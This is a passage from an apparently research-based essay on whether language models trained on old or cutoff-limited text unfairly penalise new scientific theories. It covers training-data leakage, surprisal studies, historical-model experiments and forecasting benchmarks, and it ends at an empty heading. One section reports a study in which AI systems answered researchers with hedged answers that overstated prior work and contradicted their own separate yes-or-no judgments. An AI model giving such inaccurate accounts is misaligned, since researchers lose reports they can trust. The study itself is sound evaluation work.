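Leakage occurs when a historical model's training data contains later knowledge. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who first took office in 1933, and listed several of his laws. Levine and colleagues had filtered the training text for anachronisms, but the filter missed some. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains information about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany.

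Misdated documents are one cause. Library catalogs often date a periodical by the year it began, so a date filter can let in volumes published much later. TypewriterLM correctly gave 1918 as the year of Czechoslovakia's founding, and Luo and colleagues traced this to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a congressional journal that began in 1789. The same error could bring a 1970 geology paper into a training set meant to end in 1913, if the paper's journal began before the cutoff.

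Modern editions are another cause of contamination, as Liu found with Chinese texts. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth century, because his surname is also the name of a dynasty. Liu then built a stricter process and checked the result with markers that the process had not used, but still found at least four books apparently written after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor of 1924. None of Liu's tests of the finished model revealed this contamination.

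A model's answers are a poor way to measure leakage. Under the stricter scoring, TypewriterLM recalled about one of 1,168 events from after its cutoff. But it recalled only one in 16 events from before its cutoff, so for each leaked event it can recall, its training data may contain around 15 more that it can't.

Even rare leakage of later text into the training data can distort the rating of a theory that had little support. Suppose one in 10,000 of the training passages about the history of continents came from after 1967 and stated continental drift as a fact. A model that matched the frequencies of its text would give drift a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. Its measured penalty could not exceed about 13 bits, even if the old text alone would have produced a penalty of 30 bits. Later writers mostly endorse the theories that won, so leakage tends to make the penalty on those theories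 look too small.

### Modern teachers

Teaching a model to answer questions rather than continue passages normally requires thousands of sample chatbot conversations, and none exist from 1910. Levine and colleagues instead made question-and-answer pairs from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. They then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during further training, and a stronger Claude model to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this shapes talkie in anachronistic ways. After such training, an earlier version answered in bulleted lists, as modern chatbots typically do.

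Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing the answers in TypewriterLM's training examples to contain only words from a particular pre-1914 passage, plus common function words such as "the". Modern models still helped write some of the questions and choose the examples.

This final training can change a model's probabilities as well as its conversational style. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) scored both versions of talkie by the probability they gave to correct answers from old books. On questions of knowledge and inference, the original version ranked the right answer first 44% of the time, compared with 25% for the conversational version. The original is therefore better for measuring a prior, even though the conversational version is better at answering questions.

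### What surprisal after the cutoff measures

The best-known results from historical models are graphs of surprisal over time. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from a *New York Times* feature and measured talkie's surprisal at each in bits per byte. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Talkie's leaked knowledge of the 1930s and 1940s may partly explain why the rise came late.

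Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. The table gives averages in bits per byte before and after each model's cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 1.41 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 1.40 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 1.19 |
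| Llama 3.1 (modern) | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 | 1.42 |

The last row shows the same effect in a modern model. It divides the events at 2023, and Llama's surprisal rises as much as the historical models' because its training text does not cover the later events, of which there are only 38. Llama's surprisal across the decades before 2023 serves as a control, and it stays flat or even declines slightly. Descriptions of twentieth-century events are therefore no harder to predict in themselves, and the historical models' surprisal rises because their training text does not cover those events.

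That is still different from assigning an event a low probability. TypewriterLM's increase of 0.37 bits per byte adds up to 37 bits over a 100-byte description. A description of the founding of the United Nations could easily take that many extra bits just because the name is new, even if the model gave a high probability to some international body of the kind. Measuring a penalty requires comparing the description with a rival, such as a description of a false event in equally unfamiliar words.

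Surprisal also depends on which texts a model was trained on. Liu divided Lüshi-1840's surprisal on Chinese annals compiled after 1840 by a modern model's, and found that this ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For four other modern models, the same figure was between 0.99 and 1.01. But Lüshi-1840's surprisal rose gradually, starting before the cutoff. The court chronicles in its training text stop at 1820, because officials did not compile the next reign's until 1856. When Liu trained smaller models with and without later court records, adding the records reduced the figure from 1.33 to 1.16.

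A model trained on English text up to 1920 would probably give continental drift almost as low a probability as one trained on text up to 1910, because Wegener's book had not yet been translated into English.

### How style distorts the comparison

*Chronologic* consists of 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. For some questions, a model has to fill a gap in a passage, and for others it has to write what a certain kind of author would have written. In one form of the test, the model is given a genuine answer and several wrong or anachronistic ones, and the answer to which it assigns the highest probability per token counts as its choice.

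Large modern models did badly on the gap-filling questions in this form. Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion parameters, chose the genuine answer 11% of the time, while talkie chose it 40% of the time. Underwood and colleagues explain that the answers are long enough for style to determine their probability, so a modern model can assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in familiar prose than to a right one in old-fashioned prose. The fairest comparison is with a model of the same design as talkie that Levine and colleagues trained on modern web pages. Talkie scored 21 percentage points higher than this model on gap-filling, but only 10 points higher on knowledge and inference.

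A historical model has the opposite bias. If a researcher words the old theory like an old textbook and the new theory like a modern one, the model will penalize the new theory for its style. A style that raised TypewriterLM's surprisal by only 8% would add about ten bits to a 100-byte sentence, as much as the entire penalty in the drift example.

The ranking changed when the models had to write their own answers. The conversational talkie model gave acceptable answers to 6% of the gap-filling questions, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 93%. Historical models are therefore relatively good at recognizing what someone of the period might have written but poor at producing it, and an experiment that only asks them to invent a theory tests only the weaker skill.

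Talkie's prior also mixes opinions from different years, such as 1850 and 1930, because the model learned from text written up to 1930. When Underwood and colleagues asked it to write as if in particular years, its style was about 13 years too late on average. When they gave another model, GPT-5.4, the wrong author and date for each question, its scores fell by 6 to 14 points. A prompt that names a kind of book and its date, such as a geology textbook of 1929, can therefore change the result and should be part of any test.

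### GPT-1900 and the new physics

Hla's *Machina Mirabilis* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to test whether a historical model could reach the conclusions that physicists reached after 1900. Hla gave GPT-1900 prompts about blackbody radiation, the photoelectric effect and relativity, and a modern language model graded the answers. Blackbody radiation is the light that a hot object gives off. Max Planck explained it in 1900 by assuming that energy comes in fixed amounts. In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein explained this in 1905 by treating light as packets of energy.

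Some of the answers seemed successful, but Hla doubted them, with good reason. Anyone who writes a prompt about the photoelectric effect has already picked out a puzzle that turned out to matter, and picking it out was a large part of the work in 1900. The grader knows the modern theory and may read it into a vague sentence. As Luo and colleagues point out, the model was also trained to answer questions using responses that modern language models wrote freely, so it could have picked up ideas from after the cutoff.

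An answer can also sound modern because it repeats an old idea. Newton thought that light consists of particles, and many books printed before 1900 contain this idea. A model's statement that light comes in small portions may therefore repeat Newton. A model could also produce a modern-sounding answer by chance. If 1% of its answers contained a phrase that a grader would accept as a quantum idea, the probability of at least one such phrase in 100 answers would be 63%. To interpret a success, a reader needs to know how often the model made equally bold statements that were wrong.

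Hla's most useful result doesn't depend on a grader. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to a classical wording and a modern wording:

log-odds = log2(P(classical wording) / P(modern wording))

A positive result means the modern wording was penalized, and its size is the penalty in bits. GPT-1900 gave the classical wording a higher probability, and further training on physics texts increased the difference. This is evidence that a prior learned from text can penalize a new theory.

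In the Galileo example, specialist writing could have been more favorable to the new theory than the library as a whole, if a fair share of astronomers were Copernicans. Physics before 1900 had no such minority supporting quantum theory or relativity, so more specialist writing meant more classical physics. Adding textbooks to improve a model's scientific knowledge may also increase its penalty on theories that contradict them.

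But the comparison can't fully separate a preference for a theory from familiarity with its vocabulary. Physicists of the 1890s often wrote about the ether, and a model trained on more of their work will give a higher probability to any sentence in their terms, including false ones. The preference may also have been justified by the evidence in the text. Planck's formula and the best measurements of the photoelectric effect came after 1899, and a careful reasoner without them should have favored classical physics. The result would count against the model only if the preference persisted after the model was shown the new measurements.

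A researcher could take this further with GPT-1905, which has the same design as GPT-1900, by giving both models the same pairs of statements and checking whether five more years of literature reduced the penalty. According to its model card, GPT-1905's training text covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of electrons but not special relativity. The comparison would be imperfect because GPT-1905 was also trained on nearly twice as much text. That text comes from books and newspapers, so it may lack Lorentz's equations of 1904, which appeared in a scientific journal. The model's cutoff also just excludes the English version of Poincaré's lecture.

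### A moving Earth from Earth-centered books

*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, by Francesco De Bernardis, describes an experiment on the Copernican revolution. In the first phase, De Bernardis trained a very small model (110 million parameters) on 2,851 general works from a free online library, after removing astronomy. He then trained a copy further on English translations of pre-Copernican astronomy, including Ptolemy, Aristotle and Sacrobosco. A filter removed passages about a Sun-centered system from both collections. Each model wrote 15 continuations for each of 112 openings, and a modern language model labeled them.

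| Share of continuations that | General texts only | With old astronomy added |
|---|---|---|
| Mention a moving Earth | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Clearly assert that it moves | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Clearly favor a central or motionless Earth | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Discuss astronomy without taking a side | 41.0% | 54.8% |

These percentages don't show that the model discovered anything. Almost all of its text was only partly coherent. In one continuation, "the whole earth moves on its axis" appears in the middle of a muddled passage about Saturn and the zodiac. Most of the mentions, about 82% for the first model, came in response to questions rather than unfinished statements, so the form of the prompt mattered a lot.

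The training text may also have contained the idea of a moving Earth. The general collection included fairly recent books, and the model trained only on that collection mentioned a moving Earth more often, which suggests that the filter missed some modern references. A model could also learn of the idea from Aristotle and Ptolemy, who both argue at length that the Earth does not move, if the filter missed those pages.

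Adding old astronomy texts made the small model's continuations more hedged, but not more firmly Earth-centered. Phrases such as "it seems" and "according to" appeared in 20% of continuations, up from 12%. Medieval scholars often reported several opinions without choosing one, and a prior learned from text depends on how confidently people wrote as well as on what they thought.

In the second phase, De Bernardis fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model whose training data certainly covered the solar system, on the same historical astronomy texts. This time, the style of explanation was labelled separately from the position taken. An explanation counted as premodern if it used devices such as celestial spheres or epicycles, the small circles on which planets move in Ptolemy's system.

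| Share of continuations | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Premodern explanation | 31% | 65% |
| Earth-centered | 8% | 16% |
| Sun-centered | 21% | 3% |
| Earth-centered, among the premodern ones | 24% | 24% |
| Sun-centered, among the premodern ones | 13% | 2% |

De Bernardis concludes that tuning mainly changed how often the model gave premodern explanations. About 24% of those explanations put the Earth at the center, both before and after tuning. When the same opening produced different results before and after tuning, the explanation changed from modern to premodern in 25% of cases, and the position changed from Sun-centered to Earth-centered in 3%.

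The last row, however, shows that among premodern explanations, the odds of an Earth-centered position over a Sun-centered one rose from about 2:1 to 11:1, a shift of 2.5 bits, compared with 3.9 bits over all continuations. Within the premodern style, tuning nearly eliminated Sun-centered statements without making Earth-centered ones more frequent, and most of the difference went to text that favored neither theory. Counting only Earth-centered statements would therefore underestimate the penalty. The counts are small, with roughly 22 Sun-centered continuations in the premodern style before tuning and 8 after.

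Even before tuning, the modern model took an Earth-centered position in 13% of its replies to astronomical openings written in an old style, and in none of its replies to general openings. The model still contained modern astronomy, but the old wording made an author from an earlier era the most probable source of the next sentence. A single prompt can therefore produce a penalty that reflects the implied author more than the theory.

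### A test for drift and germ theory

The cutoff dates of the existing models are poorly suited to the other two revolutions. TypewriterLM's training text ends in 1913, before English readers had heard much of Wegener. Talkie's runs to the end of 1930, so it includes the English translation of his book, Jeffreys's objections and the hostile American volume of 1928. Talkie is therefore the best available model for continental drift, though its text predates all the evidence that settled the question. Levine and colleagues chose the 1930 cutoff because American works published up to then are in the public domain, so a similar model ending in 1960 would need text that is harder to obtain.

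For germ theory, a model's training text should end around 1840, but no English model has that cutoff. TimeCapsuleLLM, which was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, did not correctly recall a single event when Luo and colleagues tested it. A researcher could train new models on TypewriterLM's collection, with cutoffs of 1840, 1860 and 1884. Each of the small models in Liu's series took about four hours to train on one processor, so this would take little computation, but models that small may not be able to interpret the statements.

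**Matched statements.** The basic measurement would use two sentences that differ as little as possible, such as "The continents have moved apart" and "The continents have stayed in place". Neither should contain terms from after the cutoff. The sentences will still differ in ordinary ways, because some phrases are commoner than others. To correct for this, the researcher can measure the same pair in a setting where nobody's opinion about geology is at issue:

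penalty = (surprisal of new − surprisal of old, as a claim) − (surprisal of new − surprisal of old, in a neutral setting)

Suppose that after "Geologists have established that", the new statement takes 31 bits to encode and the old one 19, a difference of 12. After "The pupil copied out the following words:", they take 27 and 22, a difference of 5. The wording then accounts for five of the 12 bits, and the penalty is the other seven. Direct questions would be a useful second measure, since "yes" and "no" are too short for style to matter much. Asking both whether continents move and whether they are fixed would show whether the answers are consistent.

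The penalty should be measured with many paraphrases of each pair of sentences, because it can vary with wording. If it varies between paraphrases with a standard deviation of six bits, the average of 36 paraphrases has a standard error of one bit. Some paraphrases should come from books of the period by supporters and opponents, which also protects against a researcher's modern phrasing. Talkie's twin was trained on text that says continents move, so if it also appears to penalize drift, the wording of the test sentences is probably the cause.

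The test should also include failed challengers from about the same time. For continental drift, these could be the schemes that derived the Earth's shape from a tetrahedron or a pentagon. For relativity, GPT-1905 could rate Blondlot's N-rays, which were still in the news in 1904. A good prior would penalize the failures more than the successes.

Leakage could produce this result, since later writers praise the winning theories and mock the losing ones. The researcher would have to search the training text for later accounts of each theory, remove them and train again. Searching for terms such as "plate tectonics" is easy, but Liu's audit suggests using several kinds of marker, including some not used in the original cleaning.

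The last part tests how the model updates as evidence arrives in stages. The researcher adds short reports to the prompt one at a time, written in the style of the period, and measures the log-odds after each. For continental drift, the first report could describe the matching rocks of Brazil and South Africa, the next the traces of glaciers in India, and a later one the symmetrical magnetic stripes on the ocean floor. The change in log-odds after each report is the model's Bayes factor in bits. Specialists could estimate what each Bayes factor should be, ideally from accounts disguised to hide which theory won.

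A report shown to the model should not name either theory, because a language model tends to repeat words it has just read. Adding reports that favor fixed continents, and reports about something unrelated, would show whether the model responds to the evidence or only to the subject. The order of the reports should not change the final odds.

Historical models are weak, so each needs to be tested on an easier version of the task first. For example, a model could estimate whether a visitor in a story came by train or on foot, before and after reading that his boots were muddy. If it can't update on the boots, its failure to update on the glacial evidence wouldn't show whether it is biased against continental drift.

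The possible results would have different practical meanings:

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Equal penalties on successes and failures, with normal updating | The prior is cautious and uninformative, and evidence can correct it |
| Smaller penalties on successes, with no leakage found | The old text contained signs of which theories would succeed |
| Larger penalties on successes | The old text was misleading about which challengers to take seriously |
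| Normal updating on everyday stories and little on the disputed theory | The model learned to discount the evidence as well as to doubt the theory |

The last result would be the most worrying for a system like Scientist AI, because the limit on the harm a low prior can do depends on the system weighing evidence correctly.

Three revolutions would be too few to distinguish between these results. A model that rated theories at random would still place continental drift, germ theory and relativity all above their failed rivals one time in eight. With 20 pairs of successful and failed theories, it would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time. Historians could find that many pairs, but they would have to choose them before seeing the model's ratings.

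## Tests on papers published after a model's training cutoff

Every language model has a training cutoff, not only the historical ones. A model whose training text ends in August 2025 has no information about a discovery announced that September, yet people keep using it for months or years. The training-cutoff problem is that nothing in the training text reports a newer finding, and much of the text may assume the opposite. A model trained on text up to 1911 would have been in a similar position with continental drift.

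Developers have two partial remedies. They can train a new model on more recent text, though the training data may then include thousands of older papers that contradict a new one. They can also let the model search the web, which puts the new paper in its prompt, but the benefit then depends on how much the paper changes the model's answer.

The cutoff also creates a natural experiment. A paper that appeared after the cutoff can't have influenced the model's training, so researchers can measure how unexpected the paper is under the model and then see how scientists received it. They can also compare papers from before and after the cutoff to find out whether a model is relying on memory. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) does this with a model that picks out the main results of mathematics papers. If the model had relied on memory, it should have done worse on 1,418 papers posted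 after its release. It did slightly better on them, scoring 0.702 against 0.674 on older papers, perhaps because the older papers' files were less complete.

### Two million abstracts

Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, ran the largest experiment of this kind. They cite continental drift and the bacterium behind stomach ulcers as discoveries that scientists first doubted or rejected, and ask whether perplexity could identify such work early. They used more than two million papers and five open models: OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B, Llama-3-8B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and GPT-2. For each paper, they computed the perplexity of the abstract under models whose training had ended before the paper appeared. They used GPT-2, which is much older than the others, only for 297,101 papers with known review times.

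To check that perplexity tracks surprise, they collected 33 papers behind three lists of notable 2024 science, from *Nature*, *Physics World* and *Chemical & Engineering News*. They also looked at 354 retracted papers (186 for DeepSeek). The table gives average perplexities.

| Model | All natural and social science papers | Breakthrough lists | Retracted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 13.6 | 18.7 | 15.6 |
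| OLMo-7B | 10.6 | 14.3 | 12.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.2 | 11.8 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 10.4 | 13.3 | 12.1 |

The breakthrough papers and the retracted papers both had higher than average perplexity under every model, and under Llama the retracted papers had the highest. Journals retract papers for many reasons, including fraud and careless errors, so not all of these are failed theories. Still, the pattern fits the history of polywater and N-rays, two claims that departed from accepted science and turned out to be wrong.

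The most perplexing papers appeared more often than other papers both in the 5% of journals with the highest citation rates and in the 5% with the lowest. Within the top journals, more perplexing papers received fewer early citations. In the arts and humanities, however, the most perplexing papers were less likely to appear in leading journals.

Reviewers disagreed slightly more about perplexing papers. Zhang and Evans examined 8,005 conference papers with public reviews and measured the gap between each paper's highest and lowest rating. The gap averaged 2.22 points for the fifth of papers most perplexing to OLMo-1B and 2.12 for the least perplexing fifth. The difference was small enough to be chance when perplexity was measured with Llama or DeepSeek. Reviewers of perplexing papers also used words such as "perhaps" and "might" more often.

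The contrast between funders is larger. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of perplexity multiplied the odds that a paper had funding from DARPA, the US military's agency for speculative research, by 2.2 to 3.6. It roughly halved the odds of funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Zhang and Evans take this as a sign that DARPA is unusually good at finding work that could change a field.

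### Effect sizes and wording

The effect for the breakthrough papers is moderate, at 0.44 to 0.68 standard deviations depending on the model, and uncertain because there are only 33 of them. Under Llama, the difference in average perplexity was 2.6, with a range of about 1.3 to 3.9 after allowing for the usual margin of error.

This difference is of little use for finding breakthroughs. About a fifth of all papers had a perplexity under Llama at least as high as the average for papers on the lists. If half of the breakthrough papers scored that high, such scores were about 2.5 times as common among them as among other papers, which is 1.3 bits of evidence. A score that high would raise a paper's chance of being on one of the lists from about 1 in 54,000 to 1 in 22,000.

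The effects on reviewers are much smaller. The strongest correlation between perplexity and reviewers' average ratings was 0.07, which accounts for half a percent of the variation. Ratings rose with perplexity, and in journals the odds of very fast acceptance increased with perplexity more than the odds of very slow acceptance did. These results are hard to reconcile with a general resistance to surprising work.

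After adjustment for field, date and length of abstract, a one-unit rise in log perplexity still roughly doubled the odds of publication in a top journal. But it raised the odds of publication in a bottom journal by only 12 to 37%, compared with 65 to 105% before the adjustment. Much of the apparent tendency of perplexing papers to end up in bottom journals therefore came from differences between fields and in how authors write abstracts.

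The funding figures have no such adjustment and probably need one. NIH pays for medical research, where abstracts often follow a standard form, while DARPA pays for a lot of computing and engineering. Papers at leading AI conferences that won no award averaged 12.8 under Llama, higher than the average for the breakthrough lists, so an agency that funded typical AI papers would seem to favor surprising work.

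Zhang and Evans tested the influence of wording by replacing up to ten words in each of 1,000 abstracts with synonyms. Perplexity changed by less than half a standard deviation, and they conclude that it reflects meaning and not just phrasing. But breakthrough papers differ from other papers by only about half a standard deviation, so a change of that size is not negligible. Random synonyms also leave most of an author's style in place. Words such as "paradigm", "unprecedented" and "create" were more common in abstracts with high perplexity, and authors can add these words to any paper. In eight abstracts that Zhang and Evans examined word by word, the least expected passages described methods in five and findings in three.

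A measure that ignores phrasing would help to settle this. *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (2026) describes one that scores a paper by how improbable its combination of concepts or cited journals is, given current trends. It also measures prescience, which is how far an initially surprising combination later became routine. Prescience is closer to what happened with continental drift than the 2024 lists are. Editors admired the papers on those lists almost at once, so those papers can't show how a model would treat a theory that most experts reject for fifty years.

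### New research described as old

Researchers also ask models for opinions about new ideas, which perplexity does not measure. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from highly rated papers accepted at a 2026 conference on language models. The papers became public in July 2026 or later, after all six tested systems had been trained. Each system searched for earlier work, with the paper that answered the question excluded, and replied to a researcher who asked whether anyone had already studied the question. In a new session with the same evidence, the system then had to answer only yes or no and give a probability.

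| System | Judged the question unstudied | Said so plainly in a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |

The normal answers rarely included a claim that someone had fully studied the question. They usually hedged by describing it as partly studied or mostly covered by related papers. One question was whether a model could use a few of someone's past decisions to predict which personal information they will share. Sol's normal answer began, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." Its separate judgment was no, with a 30% probability of earlier work.

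A hedge can be accurate, since most research builds on something similar, but the answers also exaggerated what the related papers had done. On these 40 questions, Astra, Luna and Sonnet described 43 cited papers as answering a question completely or in all but one respect, and an independent check found 34 of these descriptions wrong. When the systems checked the papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of those 34 descriptions.

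The closest earlier paper seems to cause much of the hedging. In another set of questions, Zyskind replaced that paper with one that shared only the general topic, and the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%, while the separate judgments hardly changed. The bias also runs in one direction. When someone had studied a question and the answering paper was available, the systems plainly said it had been studied in 88 to 100% of answers.

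More capable models made better judgments but had a larger gap between their judgments and their answers. Across 22 models given identical papers, capability and gap size had a correlation of 0.81, so better reasoning might not remove the bias. Zyskind did remove it with a simple change to the procedure, building each answer from the system's own yes-or-no judgment and its separate checks of the cited papers. Astra's share of plain answers rose from 8% to 95%. Telling the systems to state their judgment first helped much less, because they then described earlier work in a way that still made the question sound partly answered.

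The study also shows how results can mislead without a cutoff. On research ideas from 2022 and 2023, the systems classified 58% of the ideas reviewers had rated most novel as already studied, compared with 28% of the least novel. The systems also recognized the most novel ideas most often, so they may have been counting the paper they were assessing as prior work.

Most of Zyskind's questions are about machine learning, and language models did the labeling. Other models read the answers while playing the role of researchers. Hedged answers led these models to recommend explaining what was new, but almost never to recommend dropping the project. No one has tested the effect on human researchers.

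### Absorbing an idea

A model that describes a new idea as mostly known may still give it a high probability, because it doesn't distinguish the idea from an older one that it rates as probable. The harm is that the description leaves out what is new. When physicists in 1906 wrote of a single "Lorentz-Einstein" theory, whether to defend or attack it, they obscured Einstein's claim that no observer's time is the true one. Many of Semmelweis's critics added decaying matter to their list of causes of childbed fever, which left them with little reason to look for a common cause.

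Evidence can correct a low prior, but it doesn't help if a system has merged a new theory with its rival, because the system then credits every finding to both and the odds between them never change. Measuring the penalty would also miss this problem, since a merged theory appears to have no penalty. Before evidence can help, the system has to work out what the new theory predicts that the old one does not.

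Zyskind's systems could often recognize such differences when they checked one paper at a time, so they failed mainly when writing up the result. But the study covered only whether anyone had investigated a question. A system can correctly identify a theory as untested and still give it far too low a probability.

### Generated theories and later papers

Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, tested probabilities more directly, using theories written by an AI system. The system, Theorizer, uses GPT-4.1, whose training cutoff is June 2024, to produce theories about AI and language processing. Each theory contains one or two laws, such as a claim that one quantity increases another under certain conditions. In half of the runs the model relied only on memory, and in the other half it also received up to 100 papers per topic, from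 as late as June 2025. The system was prompted separately for accurate theories and for novel ones.

The researchers then ran a backtest, which checks predictions against results that appeared after the information used to make them. A language model turned each law into about five specific predictions, searched papers from July to December 2025, and marked each relevant paper as supporting or contradicting those predictions. GPT-4.1 also estimated the probability that each law was true.

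| Instruction and source | Estimated probability | Tested predictions that papers supported | Laws with at least one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, from memory | 79% | 88% | 45% |
| Accurate, with papers | 83% | 90% | 51% |
| Novel, from memory | 67% | 34% | 4% |
| Novel, with papers | 76% | 61% | 16% |

The model was slightly underconfident about the accuracy-focused laws and overconfident about the novelty-focused ones. Working from memory, it gave the novelty-focused laws average odds of about two to one in favor, but the later papers supported about one prediction in three. It therefore overrated these laws by two bits instead of penalizing them. Access to recent papers cut the error to about one bit.

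This does not show that text-trained priors favor unpopular theories in general. The model was rating laws it had produced on request, and it may rate its own work generously. A law counted as novel if it was absent from the papers on its topic, even if it didn't contradict them. There were also few tests of novel laws. Only 34 of the 799 laws from memory had any relevant paper, and those 34 may not resemble the rest. Jansen and colleagues add that scientists often leave negative results unpublished, which would make all the laws look more successful than they were.

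Backtests are weakest for revolutionary theories. Scientists mostly test ideas they already take seriously, so six months of papers will contain few tests of an idea nobody else has had. Even after Vine and Matthews explained the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor in 1963, the most convincing evidence from the stripes did not come until 1966.

*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can produce the right idea at all. It gave them summaries of two earlier papers and asked for the main insight of a later paper that combined them. General-purpose models, including Gemini 3 Pro, scored close to 5 out of 10 for similarity to the real insight, which typically meant they had the right topic but missed the contribution. A model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on this task, scored 34% higher than Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the shortfall therefore came from how developers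 had trained the general models, not from a lack of the necessary ideas in the text. The task was still much easier than Einstein's, because someone had already chosen the two papers to combine.

### Whether surprising results are harder to predict

If priors learned from text penalize surprising findings, models should give those findings too little probability before publication. Two large benchmarks come close to testing this, but their main results do not separate findings that surprised specialists from those they expected.

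Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions for six models. The models were fairly good at choosing which of four methods would make an advance possible. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time for advances after its cutoff. But all six models did no better than guessing, scoring between 45% and 53%, when asked whether a particular advance would happen by a certain date.

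One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain type of drug strengthens opioid pain relief in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then, but researchers did show it. The reasoning was still sensible, since most detailed claims of this kind don't come true by the stated date, and one wrong answer does not make the prior wrong.

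The scores are also weak evidence about new discoveries in particular. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 did only about one percentage point better for advances from before its cutoff, which its training text could have covered. If a model does no better than chance on those advances, its failure on later ones may come from the form of the question.

Wu and colleagues also found that the models' predicted dates were too late, by a median of four months for one model and more than two years for another. They call this a systematic bias, but some of it could come from the choice of cases, since every advance in the test had happened by March 2026. Suppose ten equally plausible advances will arrive one per year over the next ten years. A good forecaster who can't tell them apart would guess about five years for each. A test at the end of the second year would include only the first two, and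 both guesses would be too late.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) tested whether models could predict the results of 405 physics, chemistry and biology experiments reported in papers that appeared after March 2025. The models were right 14 to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. But the experts could tell which results were predictable. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of the confidence they reported.

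That flat line is more worrying for a Bayesian system than the low accuracy. Any good forecaster will do worse on surprising results, because good forecasts give those results a low probability. A forecaster would be at fault if it gave 5% to outcomes that occur 20% of the time. Sehwag and colleagues could look for a penalty in their existing data by comparing the models' accuracy on results the experts predicted correctly with the models' accuracy on results the experts got wrong.

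### Showing a model the new finding

A search tool can put a new paper in the model's prompt, but experiments have found different effects on the model's answers. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments. In one, researchers replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. In the other, they wrote fluent passages arguing for the contrary answer, and models changed their answers about 96% of the time. A new discovery might therefore have much less effect if it appears as a single odd number in a table than if it comes with a full explanation.

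*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that every model it tested raised its probability for a hypothesis after supporting evidence and lowered it after contrary evidence. The size of the change differed substantially between models that saw the same evidence in the same order, so they can't all have had the right Bayes factor. The models that Filbry and colleagues tested also generally broke Bayes' rule when they updated without the tools that improved their results.

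Models sometimes hold too firmly to their earlier beliefs and sometimes revise them too much. *DERELAB* (2026) finds that nearly all models show confirmation bias in logic puzzles whose facts change over several turns. They handle new information worse when it conflicts with their earlier answer. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) finds that models overreact to early results when choosing which biochemical variants to test next. Their beliefs moved most after the first batch, and by more than the data justified, so they were not stuck on their priors in that task. However, measurements of a new molecule may contradict little that the model has read, whereas a theory like continental drift contradicts a whole literature.

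*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) isolated the effect of expectations with a puzzle. Twelve imaginary laboratories have reported biology experiments, but a copying error has reversed the results from some laboratories, so that increases appear as decreases. Two laboratories report each experiment. If their reports agree, either both records are reversed or neither is. If they disagree, exactly one is. The model must identify the laboratories whose records are reversed. The best answer satisfies 23 of 24 logical conditions, and the second-best satisfies 22.

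The researchers wrote two versions of each puzzle with identical logic. In one version, the rival answer fit textbook biology better. In the other, neither answer fit better.

| How the puzzle was presented | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| As bare logical conditions | 96% | 90% |
| As reports, with biology favoring neither answer | 79% | 77% |
| As reports, with biology favoring the rival | 27% | 65% |

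Expected biology made a large difference to Claude's answers, while the difference for GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance. The biology should not have determined the answer, because the instructions allowed for only one faulty comparison and the rival answer violated two conditions. It was still reasonable to consider, since a laboratory whose results keep contradicting well-known effects may well have reversed records.

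When Zeevi and colleagues asked Claude to put the biology-favored reports into formal terms, it found the best answer 44% of the time. This rose to 92% when they added a sentence saying that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment. The sentence contained no new results and only clarified which kind of comparison the reports allowed, so Claude's main difficulty was probably working out what the evidence implied. In a Bayesian system, this would appear as a wrong Bayes factor, which a better prior would not fix.

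### Models with a new cutoff every month

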